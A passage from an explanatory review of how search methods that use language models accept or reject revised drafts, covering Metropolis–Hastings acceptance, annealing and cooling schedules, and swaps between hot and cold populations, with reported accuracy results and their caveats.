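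Li argues that annealing could add little because the model kept proposing similar, conventional solutions, and most of the improvement came in the first round. This explanation may not apply to the longer searches in *ShinkaEvolve*, where keeping only improvements did worse. Li expects that annealing could help on tasks with more local optima.

The Metropolis–Hastings rule accepts some worse drafts for a different reason. It aims to visit drafts in proportion to a target distribution π, so that good drafts come up often but alternatives still appear. If q(d′ | d) is the probability of proposing d′ from d, the chance of accepting d′ is

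min(1, [π(d′) q(d | d′)] / [π(d) q(d′ | d)])

The q terms correct for the model being much more likely to generate some drafts than others. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) applies the rule to a model's answers by choosing a random position, regenerating the text from there, and accepting or rejecting the new version. In *Sample, Don't Search* (2025), the acceptance probability depends on the difference between the two versions' reward scores.

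Zhang, Lian and Li (2026), in *Verbalized Particle Posterior*, used a simplified version to find rules that explain labelled examples. They could not calculate the q terms for text from a language model, so their program compares only how well the old and new rules fit a batch of ten examples. With their settings, a new rule that makes one more mistake than the old one has about a 5 percent chance of acceptance, and one that makes two more has about a 0.3 percent chance.

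Their program kept ten rules and combined their predictions. On a task that depended on whether a sum was even, accuracy was 97.2 percent with the acceptance step and 75.0 percent when the program accepted every revision. This comparison isolates the effect of the acceptance step, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because the same method, also with ten rules, scored 90.6 percent in the main experiment and 76 percent in a test of how many rules to keep.

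Zhang and colleagues also tested a version with a cooling schedule. Early on, a rule that makes one fewer mistake than another on 40 recent examples gets only 1.3 times as much weight. By the end it gets 19 times as much, so the program explores at first and then concentrates on the best rules. The program also revises the better half of the rules at a low sampling temperature and the worse half at a higher one. This version scored 100 percent on the same task, but it differs from the first in several ways, so the result doesn't show that the schedule caused the gain. *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (2025) describes a schedule for the sampling temperature itself that draws most programs at low temperatures and a few at high ones.

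Wang, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models*, kept a hot and a cold population of candidate solutions in the same search. Selection strongly favored high scores in the cold population and gave weaker candidates more chance to survive in the hot one. The program periodically compared a candidate from each population. It always swapped them if the hot candidate scored higher, and otherwise swapped them with a probability that fell as the gap in scores grew. This moved good discoveries into the cold population without letting cold candidates take over the hot one.

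With the same number of evaluations, this search found better and more varied candidates than a standard evolutionary search. Wang and colleagues also compared it with two separate populations and with a single population sampled at a higher temperature, which helps separate the effect of swapping from that of extra randomness. In the chemistry tasks, however, the hot population's prompt also included a request for more unusual molecules, so its variety did not come from temperature alone.
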